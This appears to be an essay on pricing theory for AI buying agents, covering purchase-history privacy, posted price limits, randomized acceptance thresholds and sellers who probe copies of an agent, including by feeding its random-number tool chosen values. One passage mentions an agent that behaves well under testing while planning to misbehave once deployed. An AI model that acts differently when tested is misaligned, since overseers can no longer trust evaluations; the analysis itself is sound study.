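In the table above, a returning customer pays $59.18 while a new one pays $29.59, so every returning customer wants to look new. In Conitzer, Taylor and Wagman's model in *Who Benefits From Online Privacy?*, buyers can do this by deleting the record of their purchase, for instance by clearing their browser cookies, and they all do so if it is free.

Buyers end up worse off when they all hide their purchase history. The anonymous group then includes the high-value buyers, so the seller charges it $50 instead of $29.59. Buyers also no longer have a reason to hold back in period one, so the first price rises from $32.55 to $50. Someone who would have bought in both periods loses about $9, and everyone else with a value above $29.59 loses something too. The seller makes as much as if it had committed to ignoring purchase history. Conitzer and colleagues compare the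 buyers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because each buyer gains by hiding whatever the others do, but they lose when everyone hides. Making anonymity more expensive can help buyers up to a point, but further increases hurt them.

Recognition helps buyers in this model only because they can respond by not buying, which forces the seller to lower its first price. A copy answers whether or not its principal would have held back, so a seller that can test copies has no reason to offer that discount. The model therefore doesn't support letting sellers read buyers' agents. With full copies and the same range of values, the seller would charge each buyer their exact value in both periods. It would earn $95 per buyer, twice what it makes without recognising anyone, and buyers would keep nothing. If every agent successfully hid its value, the price would return to $50 and buyers would keep $23.75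 on average.

For the same reason, a seller with copies has little to gain from promising not to use them, unless agents' defences begin to reduce its sales. A seller who tracks purchases might promise not to use customers' histories, because customers buy less when they feel watched.

### How people respond, and mixtures of careful and careless buyers

People sometimes hold back as these models predict. Laffont and Tirole mention garment workers at Levi's who hid finished stock to avoid looking too productive, and quote an older observation that workers expected managers to cut high piece rates.

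Heiny and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment on the related choice of whether to hide a purchase record. Buyers chose between two competing sellers in each of two periods, and decided whether to reveal their first purchase. Revealing and hiding were both free. In one treatment, both sellers could see a revealed purchase. In theory, buyers should then reveal it, because the rival will use the information to offer a lower price to win them over. In the other treatment, only the seller they had bought from could see it, and in theory buyers should hide it.

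Many subjects revealed their purchases, and at first they were more willing to do so in the treatment where hiding was optimal in theory. They revealed less as the experiment went on, and people who were more worried about privacy revealed less throughout. Nobody had to give up a purchase to hide, so the experiment doesn't test the ratchet effect itself. It is closer to the case of a recognised probe, where hiding also requires no sacrifice. Agents that learn to bargain by imitating people may fail to hide when they should.

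A market will probably contain both careful and careless agents. In *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025) studied a seller who can't tell buyers who plan ahead from naive buyers who accept any price below their value. With two sales, equal weight on both periods and buyers' values spread evenly, the seller sets a high first price aimed at naive buyers and lowers it later if fewer than about 63% of buyers plan ahead. Above that share, the seller starts low, raises the price later and earns less.

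The seller's best starting price also switches in the two-value example. If a share m of buyers plan ahead, a seller who starts at $100 sells only to naive high-value buyers in period one and earns $132 − $87m in total, as long as m is no more than two-thirds. Starting at $55 earns $105 whatever the mixture. So the seller starts at $100 if fewer than about 31% of buyers plan ahead, and naive high-value buyers keep nothing. With more planners than that, it starts at $55, and naive high-value buyers get $45, the same as those who plan ahead. A naive agent can thus benefit from the presence of agents that plan ahead, provided the seller can't tell them apart. A seller who can test a copy can tell them apart, which removes this benefit.

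Patel and colleagues also found that when nearly all buyers plan ahead, adding a few naive buyers reduces the seller's revenue from two sales. A refusal becomes more convincing because it might come from a naive buyer who really does have a low value, so the planners refuse more often.

Earlier work predicted that, over an unlimited number of sales, the seller may end up giving the item away if every buyer plans ahead and cares enough about the future, and buyers' values can be as low as zero. This equilibrium disappears once there are any naive buyers. Patel and colleagues found other equilibria in which the seller learns about buyers' values and earns close to what it would with commitment, even if naive buyers are extremely rare. So an agent's owner can't rely on a long relationship to keep prices low, although Hart and Tirole's result might suggest otherwise.

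### When both sides use agents

*When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models a seller's agent and a buyer's agent that each estimate what an item is worth to the buyer. Their principals give them fixed rules in advance. The seller's agent must leave the buyer a certain share of the value, and the buyer's agent must insist on a minimum share.

The two agents can fail to trade even if their rules are identical. Suppose both rules give the buyer 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates the value at $100, so it asks for $80. The buyer's agent estimates it at $90, so it refuses to pay more than $72. Proof that the seller followed its rule wouldn't fix this, because the agents disagree about the value.

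Proof does help when the buyer suspects that the seller isn't following its rule. In one of Xie's numerical examples, the seller can let its agent aim for a high price or restrict it to one that more buyers would accept, and the buyer can require a surplus of at least 5% or 25%. When the seller has no way to prove what its agent is doing, it leaves the agent unrestricted and the buyer insists on 25%. With proof, the seller restricts its agent and the buyer accepts 5%. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before the cost of providing the proof, for an item worth either 1 or 3. So the seller gains from tying its own hands here too, as it did in the models of purchase history. (A buyer's agent can also bind itself to terms, which raises different problems.)

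In Xie's model, an offer above the most the buyer's agent will pay also makes the seller's future sales less profitable, even if the agent refuses it. Xie cites a field experiment by Anderson and Simester with customers who had recently paid a higher price for an item that the seller later discounted. Seeing deeper discounts reduced their later orders by 14.8% over 28 months. In one of Xie's numerical examples, asking 40 cents too much for an item worth $1 or $3 cuts the seller's profit on an otherwise identical sale in the next period by 37.5%. The effect fades if the seller makes no more such offers.

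An offer does this damage only if the buyer can attribute it to the seller, so probing a copy of the buyer's agent does none. The live offers that follow also do none, because a seller that has found the agent's limit can ask for one cent below it every time, and in Xie's model an offer below the limit never counts against the seller.

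## Committing to posted terms

A seller who has found an agent's limit will ask for exactly that much, and the principal can use this predictability. Suppose the buyer values the good at $100 and the seller's cost is $40. If the agent accepts any price below $100, the seller can take almost all of the $60 surplus. But if the principal binds the agent to refuse any price above $41, a seller who tests a copy will learn that it can earn either $1 or nothing. It will ask for $41, and the buyer will keep $59 of the surplus.

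Game theorists call a player in the agent's position a Stackelberg leader, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can gain by committing to a large output before its rival chooses. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, give a small example. If both firms choose a moderate output, each earns 6. If the leader commits to a large output, the follower earns 1 by staying at the moderate level and 2 by cutting back, so it cuts back and the leader earns 7. The follower would have been better off if it could not see the leader's choice.

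This advantage is fairly general. Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that a leader who can commit to any strategy, including a randomized one, does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game in which both sides choose simultaneously.

### Choosing a limit without knowing the seller's cost

A principal can set a limit of $41 only if it knows that the seller's cost is about $40. Suppose instead that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. The seller can meet a limit of L dollars if its cost is below L, which happens with probability L/100, and the buyer then keeps 100 − L dollars. The buyer's average surplus is L(100 − L)/100, which is greatest at L = 50.

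| Limit | Sellers who can meet it | Buyer's average surplus | Seller's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 25% | $18.75 | $3.13 |
| $41 | 41% | $24.19 | $8.41 |
| $50 | 50% | $25.00 | $12.50 |
| $75 | 75% | $18.75 | $28.13 |
| $100 | 100% | $0 | $50.00 |

A $50 limit prevents half of the worthwhile trades. These are the less valuable half, so the combined gains drop by only a quarter, from $50 to $37.50.

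An agent that accepts any price below $100 would also average $25 against sellers who can't probe it and think its value could be anywhere from $0 to $100. Each seller would ask for a price halfway between its own cost and $100. Against sellers who can probe it, the same agent would average nothing. So in this example the limit recovers the full $25 lost to probing, but the principal goes without the item half the time.

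The limit has to be public, because sellers who can't probe and haven't seen it would almost always ask for more than $50.

The principal doesn't have to find the best limit exactly, since setting it $10 too high or too low loses only $1 on average. Misjudging the range of sellers' costs loses more. If costs actually run from $40 to $100, the principal keeps $15 on average with the best limit, $70, but only about $8 with a limit of $50.

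### Why not haggle?

*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) studies the mirror image of this problem, in which a seller meets buyers one at a time and can commit to any way of selling, including haggling and random price cuts. If buyers are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain, a single take-it-or-leave-it price, the seller's equivalent of a single limit, does at least as well as any more elaborate procedure.

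The argument also works with the roles swapped. Any procedure the agent commits to determines how likely a seller with a given cost is to trade. A low-cost seller can always behave like one with a higher cost, so the agent has to leave it enough profit that it doesn't want to. Buying from sellers with cost c therefore costs the agent c, plus extra profit for every seller with a lower cost. When costs are spread evenly from $0 to $100, that extra profit also comes to c, and the agent's net gain is 100 − 2c. This is positive for costs below $50 and negative above, so the best procedure always buys from sellers with costs below $50 and never from those above, which is what a limit of $50 does. Roger Myerson used similar reasoning in his 1981 work on auctions.

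Suppose the agent haggles by offering $50 and, if the seller refuses, raising its offer to $60 half the time. Sellers with costs between $40 and $50 would have accepted a firm offer of $50, but now they refuse it in the hope of getting $60. The agent still buys half the time, but its average surplus falls from $25 to $24.

Riley and Zeckhauser found some exceptions. If the other side dislikes risk, it helps to accept some bids at random, with better odds for better bids. If there are only a few counterparties, it can help to go back to one who refused earlier.

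A posted limit works much better when the principal has other sellers to try. In the swapped version of the model, if there are an unlimited number of sellers with unrelated costs and approaching each one costs $1, the best limit is $10. The agent approaches ten sellers on average, so the principal spends $10 on the search and $10 on the item, and keeps $80. With only two sellers to try, the agent should start with a limit of $38 and raise it to $50 for the second.

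### What stops the principal from paying $60

All of this assumes that the limit holds. Suppose a seller with a cost of $40 refuses to go below $60. The principal can walk away with nothing or pay $60 and keep $40 of surplus. A principal who is free to choose at that point will pay, and so will an agent that recalculates its best response at each offer. A seller who foresees this won't accept $50. The seller doesn't need to be certain. It earns $10 by selling at $50 and $20 by selling at $60, so it holds out if it thinks the principal is more than 50% likely to give in.

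The limit is harder to justify when a seller's cost really is $55, because it blocks a deal that both sides want. But the principal can't tell this seller from one whose cost is $40 and who claims it is $55. If the principal renegotiates with one, it has to renegotiate with both, and the limit is in effect $60. The next seller then has reason to hold out for $70.

The limit can even encourage sellers to hold out. If sellers' costs are spread from $0 to $100, a principal's best limit is half of what the item is worth to it. A seller who knows this can infer from a limit of $50 that the item is worth $100. This helps the seller only if the principal can exceed the limit, in which case the seller knows it can hold out for up to $100.

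Human sellers often bluff about being firm. Riley and Zeckhauser remark that the ideal strategy, for sellers who can get away with it, is to announce fixed prices and then lower them when they would otherwise lose a sale. A buying agent that others can copy won't get away with a similar bluff, because the seller can replay a stalemate as often as it likes and see whether the copy ever gives in. If the agent really is firm, the same test will convince the seller of that.

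But the principal can overrule the agent, rewrite its instructions or send a second agent to pay $60, and a counterparty can't tell from the copy whether the principal will do so. *Possibly final offers* describes a takeover bidder that firmly announced a final offer and then raised its payment in shares by another 10%.

Even a limit that can't be changed may fail if it seems unfair to the other side. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 people bargain over 12 euros. One player proposed a split and the other accepted or refused. A refusal left the proposer with 2 euros and the responder with nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum. In theory, the responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer can do no better than the remaining 2, but nobody did. Across this version and another in which both players could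 commit, the average commitment was about 6.4 euros, close to an even split. In late rounds, almost every pair reached a deal when commitments were possible, while many pairs still failed to without them.

Since nobody demanded 10 euros, the experiment doesn't show whether proposers would have given in. But people often refuse very small shares in games like this, so a limit of $41 is riskier against a human seller than against a program that accepts any profit.

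### When both sides commit first

The seller can use the same tactic. If it binds itself to sell for no less than $90 while the buyer binds itself to pay no more than $50, a deal worth $60 falls through. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in 1956 how bargainers can gain by limiting their own options, and he also saw this danger.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that races to commit first could be a severe problem for advanced AI systems. Agents that care only about consequences give in to commitments they know about, so each one wants to commit before the others do. This pushes them to commit before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define a fair demand slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other's demands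 as bullying. AI systems can also make commitments that people can't, because they can alter their own code. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

The outcome of such a race depends on who learns of whose commitment. A seller who posts $90 before reading the buyer's terms isn't influenced by them, even if the buyer posted first. In ordinary trade, incompatible terms lead to a lost sale rather than a war, and the buyer can try another seller. But if many agents post aggressive terms without checking what others have posted, many worthwhile trades will fall through.

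In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, the two sides avoided this when both could commit at once. Proposers had nothing to gain from committing, but both they and the responders committed anyway, mostly to an even split. They could coordinate because everyone knew there were 12 euros to divide. A buyer and seller who don't know each other's value and cost can't tell what an even split would be.

### If the seller has to pay to look

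A leader benefits from moving first only if the follower sees its move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates this advantage. Várdy (2004), in *The value of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, studied a follower that can see the move perfectly but must give up some of its payoff to look.

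Suppose that, in the earlier example of two firms, the follower must pay a small fee to see the leader's output. If the follower is sure that the leader will choose a large output, it saves the fee and cuts back its own. But if the follower is going to cut back without looking, the leader can earn 10 from a moderate output instead of 7 from a large one. The follower can work this out too, so unless the firms randomise, the only stable outcome is for both to choose a moderate output and earn 6. Noise in what the follower sees has the same effect, because a follower who is already certain what the leader did treats any signal to the contrary as an error.

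The danger for a buyer's agent is that sellers become so sure of its $50 limit that none of them checks it. The agent could then quietly pay $60 to a seller whose cost is $55. If other sellers suspect this, they will ask for $60 too, and the limit will no longer protect the buyer.

Van Damme and Hurkens showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out random choices. If the leader occasionally departs from its usual action, the follower has a reason to pay attention to what it sees. Bagwell's game always has an equilibrium of this kind, and its outcome is close to the one with perfect observation when the noise is small. Várdy found the same for observation costs. Commitment loses all its value if neither side randomises, but if they can randomise and the observation cost is small, there is an equilibrium that restores it.

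An experiment by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, supports the reply. In each version of a game, twenty first movers chose whether to claim the leader's advantage. In the noisy versions, second movers saw a signal of that choice that was wrong 1% or 10% of the time. With 1% noise, the number of first movers who claimed the advantage rose from 13 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10% noise, it rose from 7 to 14, which matched the fifth-round number without noise. If Bagwell's prediction had been right, fewer first movers should have claimed the advantage as they learned.

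Randomising doesn't always preserve the value of commitment. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, studied contests such as two lobby groups spending money to win a favourable law. The first group always has a single best amount to spend, so it won't randomise, and the second never pays to observe its choice. Commitment is then worthless, however small the observation fee. Morgan and Várdy (2013) found the same loss of value in many standard models of competition, but also that commitment regains its value if the players aren't perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment in contests where the follower can choose how precisely to observe.

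Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer seem to make the decisive point for probing, which is that the negative results hold only if the follower is certain of the leader's choice without looking. In practice it almost never is. A seller doesn't know what the item is worth to each buyer, so it doesn't know each buyer's limit. Suppose values are spread evenly from $0 to $100 and each principal sets its limit at half its value. A seller with a cost of $40 earns an average of 50 cents per buyer by charging everyone its best single price, $45, and $1 by reading each limit. Reading is therefore worth an extra 50 cents per buyer, while seven probes of a copy cost about 8 cents. If the principal publishes the limit, reading is even more attractive because the seller doesn't have to pay for probes.

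### When one player can pay to simulate another

Researchers studying AI agents have returned to Várdy's question. Kovařík and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that Várdy studied the setting they call pure-strategy simulation, but focused on the value of commitment to the simulated player. Their 2023 paper, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, considers ordinary two-player games in which one player can pay a fee to learn the other's exact action before responding.

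If the fee for simulating the other player is too high, nobody simulates and the game is unchanged. If the fee is negative, the simulator is paid to simulate and always does, so the simulated player becomes a Stackelberg leader, meaning that it commits to a strategy first and the simulator responds. If simulation is free, there can also be equilibria in which the simulator doesn't always simulate. A principal who wants to lead might therefore do slightly more than publish its terms for free, for example by paying a few cents to any seller who quotes them back.

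The ability to simulate can help or harm either player. In the paper's story about Alice and the AI money manager, Alice expects the AI to steal and walks away if she can't simulate it. If she can test it for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she gains $16,250 on average and the company behind the AI gains $25,000. The researchers prove that when simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium that is better for both players in any game where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, apart from some games with tied payoffs.

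In another of their games, only the simulated player benefits. Without simulation, the would-be simulator earns 2 and the other player earns 1. With subsidised simulation, the other player can commit to a different action, and the simulator's best response then gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2. A buyer's binding price limit works the same way. The seller would have preferred not to be able to read the limit, but ignoring it doesn't help because the buyer will refuse any higher price.

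Simulation hurts the simulated player in a game where each player picks a number and the simulator wins if the numbers match. It never helps the simulated player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. But a posted limit can help a buyer, because the seller also loses its profit if the buyer refuses.

Simulation can also leave both players worse off. In the paper's example, two people could start a successful business together, and one of them would then protect their share of the profits with a password. If the other can simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the first refuses to join and the business never starts. An agent can safely publish its price limit but should keep its passwords and keys secret.

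Even if a copy is genuine, testing it can miss the situation that matters. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) extends these games to an agent that may face repeated tests in several scenarios and is deployed only if it behaves as intended. Such an agent might behave well in one scenario because it hopes to misbehave in another. Similarly, a seller who tests only an agent's opening responses can't tell whether the agent will keep to its limit through ten rounds of stalemate.

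### Making the terms binding and public

Following Schelling, Huck and Müller hold that a commitment is useful only if it is irreversible and the other side reliably learns about it.

If a prompt tells the agent never to pay more than $50, the principal can still reverse that limit by editing the prompt. The principal could instead make the agent's only means of payment an account that rejects any purchase above $50 until a set date. The payment provider can confirm the cap to the seller, so the seller doesn't need to trust the agent's code.

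The principal could still pay from another account. To rule this out, the principal can leave a deposit with a third party and agree to forfeit the deposit if the principal buys the item for more than $50 by any route. The deposit should be at least $50, since that is the most the principal could gain by giving in. The third party also needs a reason not to waive the penalty, such as protecting its reputation. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which people chose a minimum demand and a cost of backing down from it. The other side conceded more when that cost was high enough to make the commitment credible.

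The posted terms should apply to the total price, or a seller could charge $50 for the item and $30 for delivery. They should also cover later purchases of the same item, since the limit may reveal how much the principal values it. The expiry date should fall after the principal's own deadline for buying, or a patient seller will wait for the terms to expire. Any exceptions should depend on facts the seller doesn't control, such as a published price index.

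Before the terms take effect, the agent should check whether the seller has already committed to a price. A retailer that sells thousands of identical items at $60 won't make an exception for one buyer. If the agent has no better option, its principal should accept that price. Otherwise, the principal publishes the signed and dated terms where any seller can read them for free, and the agent links to them in its first message.

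A reputation for firmness also helps. Riley and Zeckhauser observe that large stores with established reputations are the most likely to have fixed prices, while the owner of a country antique shop who may never see a customer again can hardly avoid haggling. Most individual buyers are more like the shop owner, but a company that runs agents for thousands of principals is more like the large store, because an exception for one principal would encourage sellers to hold out against the rest.

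Posted terms are the easiest defence to predict and audit. Anyone can work out how the agent will respond to a price without running a copy of the agent. The agent doesn't have to lie about what the item is worth, and it has no reason to behave differently during a test. To check that the agent kept to its terms, an overseer needs only the terms, the offers the agent received and the payment record. The agent should have bought the item at the first qualifying offer of $50 or less and refused everything higher. The same records can help the principal set a better limit. If many sellers' final offers were only slightly above $50, the next limit should probably be higher, provided those sellers had read the terms and weren't testing whether the agent would give in.

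## Randomizing the acceptance threshold

If an agent has a fixed limit of $60, a seller who hasn't read its terms and asks the usual $80 always loses the sale. The agent could instead pick its threshold at random for each purchase, so that it sometimes accepts $80. A seller who tests copies can then learn how often the agent accepts $80, but perhaps not whether it will do so in a particular purchase.

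Whether randomizing protects the agent depends on when the random choice happens. Kovařík and colleagues compare two cases in rock, paper, scissors. In the first, a robot picks its move at random during the game. Pure-strategy simulation reveals the exact move, so a player who uses it wins every time, while mixed-strategy simulation reveals only the odds and is useless. In the second, the owner picks at random which of three robots to send, and each robot can play only one move. Both kinds of simulation then reveal the move, because the owner made the random choice before the game.

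If a principal randomly draws a threshold of $73 and writes it into the agent's prompt, a full copy of the agent includes that number, and a seller can find it with seven test offers. If the live agent instead draws its threshold after the seller gets the copy, from a source the copy lacks, the seller can learn only the odds that the agent will accept a given price.

### When testers learn only the odds

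Randomizing can remove the other side's reason to run tests. When Alice tested the AI money manager, both sides could profit because the test revealed exactly what the AI would do. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a test that reveals only how likely the AI is to take each action. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's investment robot, and she can pay $2,000 to simulate it first. If the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000. Otherwise, it steals her money.

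Bob can program the robot to cooperate just over 83% of the time, which is barely enough for Alice to lend. She then gains almost nothing on average and can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate. But without simulation Bob would have the robot steal, so she doesn't lend either.

Alice does better if she can also lend on safer terms that halve the profits and limit her loss to $25,000. Bob's robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time, or she would switch to the safer terms. At 88%, full trust earns her about $5,900 on average, which is more than the test costs. An equilibrium then exists in which she sometimes simulates the robot and both sides profit.

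A buyer's agent has a similar problem if it relies on sellers to learn its odds of accepting by testing copies. If its rule leaves a seller one cent of profit, the seller won't spend even 8 cents on testing and will ask its usual price instead. The principal should either leave the seller enough profit to cover the cost of testing or publish the odds.

Kovařík and colleagues also proved that when an agent sees the other side's move before choosing its own, mixed-strategy simulation never creates an equilibrium that is better for both sides than those that exist without simulation. The agent can respond harshly to every move but one, and respond to that one in a way that leaves the other side no more than it could have guaranteed itself, so the other side has no reason to simulate it.

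A buyer's agent that answers a final price does move second, but the theorem doesn't quite cover it. The theorem assumes that the agent never chooses a response that is worse for both sides than some other response, and refusing $70 for an item that is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $40 breaks that assumption. Simulation still can't help both sides in this example, because any price from $40 to $100 can be an equilibrium and each already divides the full $60 of surplus. Learning the agent's odds of accepting can only change how that surplus is divided.

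Hiding the exact draw does help both sides when one of them has to keep a secret. In the earlier example, one business partner refuses to join because the other could simulate its choice of password and steal the profits. If simulation reveals only the odds of each choice, a randomly generated password is safe and the business can go ahead.

### A threshold anywhere from $40 to $100

Suppose the agent is buying an item that is worth $100 to its principal and costs the seller $40. The agent draws its threshold uniformly from $40 to $100, and the seller makes one final offer.

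If the seller knows only the threshold's probability distribution, a price p sells with probability (100 − p)/60. The seller's expected profit is (p − 40)(100 − p)/60, which is greatest at p = $70. At that price, half the deals fail and the buyer gains $30 in each of the rest, for an average of $15 across all deals.

If copies reveal the draw, the seller asks for exactly the threshold. Every deal then goes through at an average price of $70, and the buyer keeps $30 on average. The seller's average profit also doubles, from $15 to $30.

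Keeping the draw secret therefore halves this buyer's surplus, so with this range of thresholds the principal would do better to announce each draw. A seller who knows the draw takes more from deals with high thresholds but never loses a sale by asking for too much.

### Making every price equally profitable

The principal can choose the odds so that a seller has no reason to ask for a high price. Suppose the agent always accepts $60 or less, and accepts a price p between $60 and $100 with probability 20/(p − 40). It then accepts $70 two-thirds of the time, $80 half the time and $100 a third of the time.

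The seller's expected profit at any of these prices is (p − 40) × 20/(p − 40), or $20, so the seller gains nothing by asking for more than $60. If it asks for $60, every deal goes through and the buyer keeps $40.

If the seller can learn the drawn threshold by testing copies, it will ask for exactly that price. With these odds, the threshold averages 60 + 20 ln 3, or about $82, so the buyer keeps about $18 on average instead of the $40 it would keep if the draw stayed secret.

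This pattern of odds comes from research on a different question: how much a buyer should learn about an item before the seller sets a price. Roesler and Szentes studied a buyer who can choose any source of information about what the item is worth to them. The seller knows which source the buyer chose but not what the buyer learned from it. Du (2016), in *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, explains that the buyer should choose information that makes the seller indifferent across a range of prices, and the seller then charges the lowest of them.

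Suppose the item costs nothing to produce and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. A buyer who learns the exact value faces a price of $50, buys half the time and gains $12.50 on average. With the best partial information, the buyer's estimate of the value ranges from about $20 to $87. Du puts the seller's revenue at 0.2036 for values between 0 and 1, or $20.36 here. The buyer always buys at that price and gains the remaining $29.64 of the $50 average value.

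A buyer with partial information can refuse a price above its estimate without binding itself in advance. If its best estimate of the item's value is $30, refusing $35 is sensible. An agent that knows the item is worth $100 gives up $20 when it refuses $80 because of a random draw, so the principal has to bind it, just as with a fixed limit. But a leak harms the partly informed buyer more. A seller who learns the estimate can charge exactly that much, which leaves the buyer nothing on average, while a seller who learns the random threshold and charges it still leaves the principal the difference between the threshold and $100.

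### If the seller misjudges the odds

A seller who earns $20 on average at any price from $60 to $100 has no reason to prefer $60 to $100. If it asks for $100, the buyer keeps nothing and two-thirds of deals fail. Kovařík and colleagues assume in their model that the simulating player breaks ties in the other's favour, on the grounds that the simulated player could usually adjust its odds slightly to remove the tie.

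The adjustment is essential here. *Disagreeing About What the Buyer Might Learn* (Libgober, 2026) shows that a tiny error in the seller's beliefs can eliminate the buyer's surplus in the Roesler and Szentes model. In the $60 example, suppose the seller thinks the agent accepts $100 in 34% of cases instead of 33.3%. The seller then expects to earn $20.40 by asking for $100, so it asks for that price.

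Sellers who estimate the odds by probing will routinely make errors like this. Suppose a seller tests $60, $70, $80, $90 and $100 a thousand times each. The agent always accepts $60, which gives the seller a profit of $20. At each of the other four prices, the seller's estimate of its profit is about equally likely to be slightly too high or slightly too low. The chance that all four estimates are below $20 is only about one in 16, so the seller will almost always choose a price above $60.

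The remedy in Libgober's model is to put extra weight on the lowest estimate. The principal in the $60 example can similarly put extra weight on the lowest threshold by accepting prices above $60 10% less often, with probability 18/(p − 40). The seller then earns $20 at $60 and an average of $18 at any higher price. After the same 5,000 probes, the chance that the seller mistakenly prefers a higher price falls below 2%.

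This remedy costs the principal nothing as long as the seller asks for $60. It does cost Libgober's buyer money. That buyer's estimates have to average out to the item's true average value, so making high estimates rarer raises the lowest estimate, which raises the price. For small errors, the cost grows with the square root of a standard measure of disagreement, so cutting the disagreement to a hundredth cuts the cost only to a tenth.

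The principal may also misjudge the seller's cost. With the original odds, a seller whose cost is $41 asks for $100, because that earns it $19.67 on average, while asking for $60 earns it $19. With the 10% margin, sellers with costs of up to about $42.85 still ask for $60.

A fixed limit of $60 avoids all of these problems. The table compares the rules when the seller's cost is $40.

| Threshold | Seller's price if it knows only the odds | Deals completed | Buyer's average surplus | Buyer's average surplus if copies reveal the draw |
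|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything below $100 | $99.99 | All | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Random, uniform from $40 to $100 | $70 | Half | $15 | $30 |
| Random, every price from $60 equally profitable | $60, if ties favour the buyer | All | $40 | $18 |
| Random, with a 10% margin for $60 | $60 | All | $40 | $20 |
| Fixed at $60 | $60 | All | $40 | $40 |

No random rule can beat a fixed limit against a seller who reads the rule and whose cost is known. If a random rule leads the seller to ask for a certain price, a fixed limit at that price leads to the same offer, and the agent always accepts it. Riley and Zeckhauser's argument extends this result to unknown costs.

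Randomizing can help if some sellers don't read the agent's rule. Suppose half of them read it and the other half always ask for $80. With a fixed limit of $60, the buyer keeps $40 from readers and nothing from the rest, for an average of $20. With a fixed limit of $80, it keeps $20 from everyone. With the random rule and its 10% margin, it keeps $40 from readers and accepts $80 from the others 45% of the time, which averages $9 from them. The overall average is $24.50. A fixed limit of $41 would do better, at $29.50, but only if the sellers who read it accept a profit of $1, which people often won't do.

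### What it costs to learn the odds

Seven probes are enough to find a fixed threshold to the nearest dollar. If the copy draws a new threshold each time, one answer reveals little, so the seller has to test the same price many times. *Pricing Query Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021) works out how many offers a seller needs to make to find a nearly optimal price. The seller makes each offer to a buyer with a freshly drawn value and learns only whether that buyer accepts. A copy that redraws its threshold for every probe behaves like this stream of buyers.

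If values lie between 0 and 1 and the seller tolerates a revenue error of e, the seller needs about 1/e² queries when the distribution of values is regular and about 1/e³ in general. A distribution is regular if v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) never falls as v rises, where F(v) is the probability of a value below v and f(v) is the density at v. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions are regular.

Measuring the acceptance rate at one price to within e takes about 1/e² queries, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Without any assumption about the distribution, a very profitable price could lie between two unprofitable ones, so the seller has to check about 1/e different prices, which takes about 1/e³ queries in total. Paes Leme and colleagues show that with a regular distribution, if revenue is about the same at four evenly spaced prices, no price between them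 can be much more profitable. This lets the seller rule out whole ranges of prices at once.

The table applies these formulas to thresholds spread over a $100 range, using the earlier estimate of 1.1 cents per probe for GPT-6.2 Sol. The numbers are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors.

| Error in average revenue | Probes, regular distribution | Cost | Probes, any distribution | Cost |
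|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 100 | $1.10 | 1,000 | $11 |
| $5 | 400 | $4.40 | 8,000 | $88 |
| $1 | 10,000 | $110 | 1,000,000 | $11,000 |

With GPT-6 Astra, which costs five times as much, 10,000 probes would cost $550 and a million $55,000. A seller with one item to sell and at most $60 to gain wouldn't spend $110 on probes, but it might spend $4.40. A retailer that meets the same agent in 10,000 deals could spend $110, or about a cent per deal. A random threshold therefore protects a buyer mainly against occasional sellers.

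The principal gains little by choosing an irregular distribution just to make probing harder, because a seller who skips the million probes needed to find the best price may lose only about $1.

Percentage accuracy can take more queries, because 1% of a small revenue is very small. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) points out that a seller with no idea of the scale of buyers' values can't guarantee any percentage accuracy with a limited number of queries. If the seller knows that the highest possible value is at most H times the lowest, it needs about H/e² queries for a regular distribution and H/e³ in general. For values between $10 and $100 and an error of 1%, that is about 100,000 or 10 million queries. *Query-Sample Tradeoffs for Revenue Maximization* (Jin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) finds that a seller who sees one buyer's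 exact value and then relies on queries needs about 1/e³ of them for regular distributions. Most items have a known market price, so a seller who probes an agent will usually have some idea of the scale.

All of these figures depend on the prober being unable to see or control the random numbers. With many agents, it can do both. If the agent gets its random number from a tool, a prober running a copy can supply the tool's answer. It can feed the copy 0.50 every time and find the matching threshold with seven probes. Or it can fix the price at $80 and find the random number at which the copy switches from accepting to refusing, which gives the exact odds at that price. Doing this for 60 prices takes about 420 probes and costs less than $5. If the prompt states the odds, the prober can read them there.

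A copy that draws one threshold per session also reveals more than one that redraws for every answer. The prober can save the session just after the draw, find the threshold by binary search, and then start a new session. Each session then yields a complete threshold instead of a yes or no. According to Paes Leme and colleagues, about 1/e² complete values are enough even for a general distribution. For an error of $1, that is 10,000 sessions of seven probes each, or 70,000 probes instead of a million.

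### Fresh noise and stored draws

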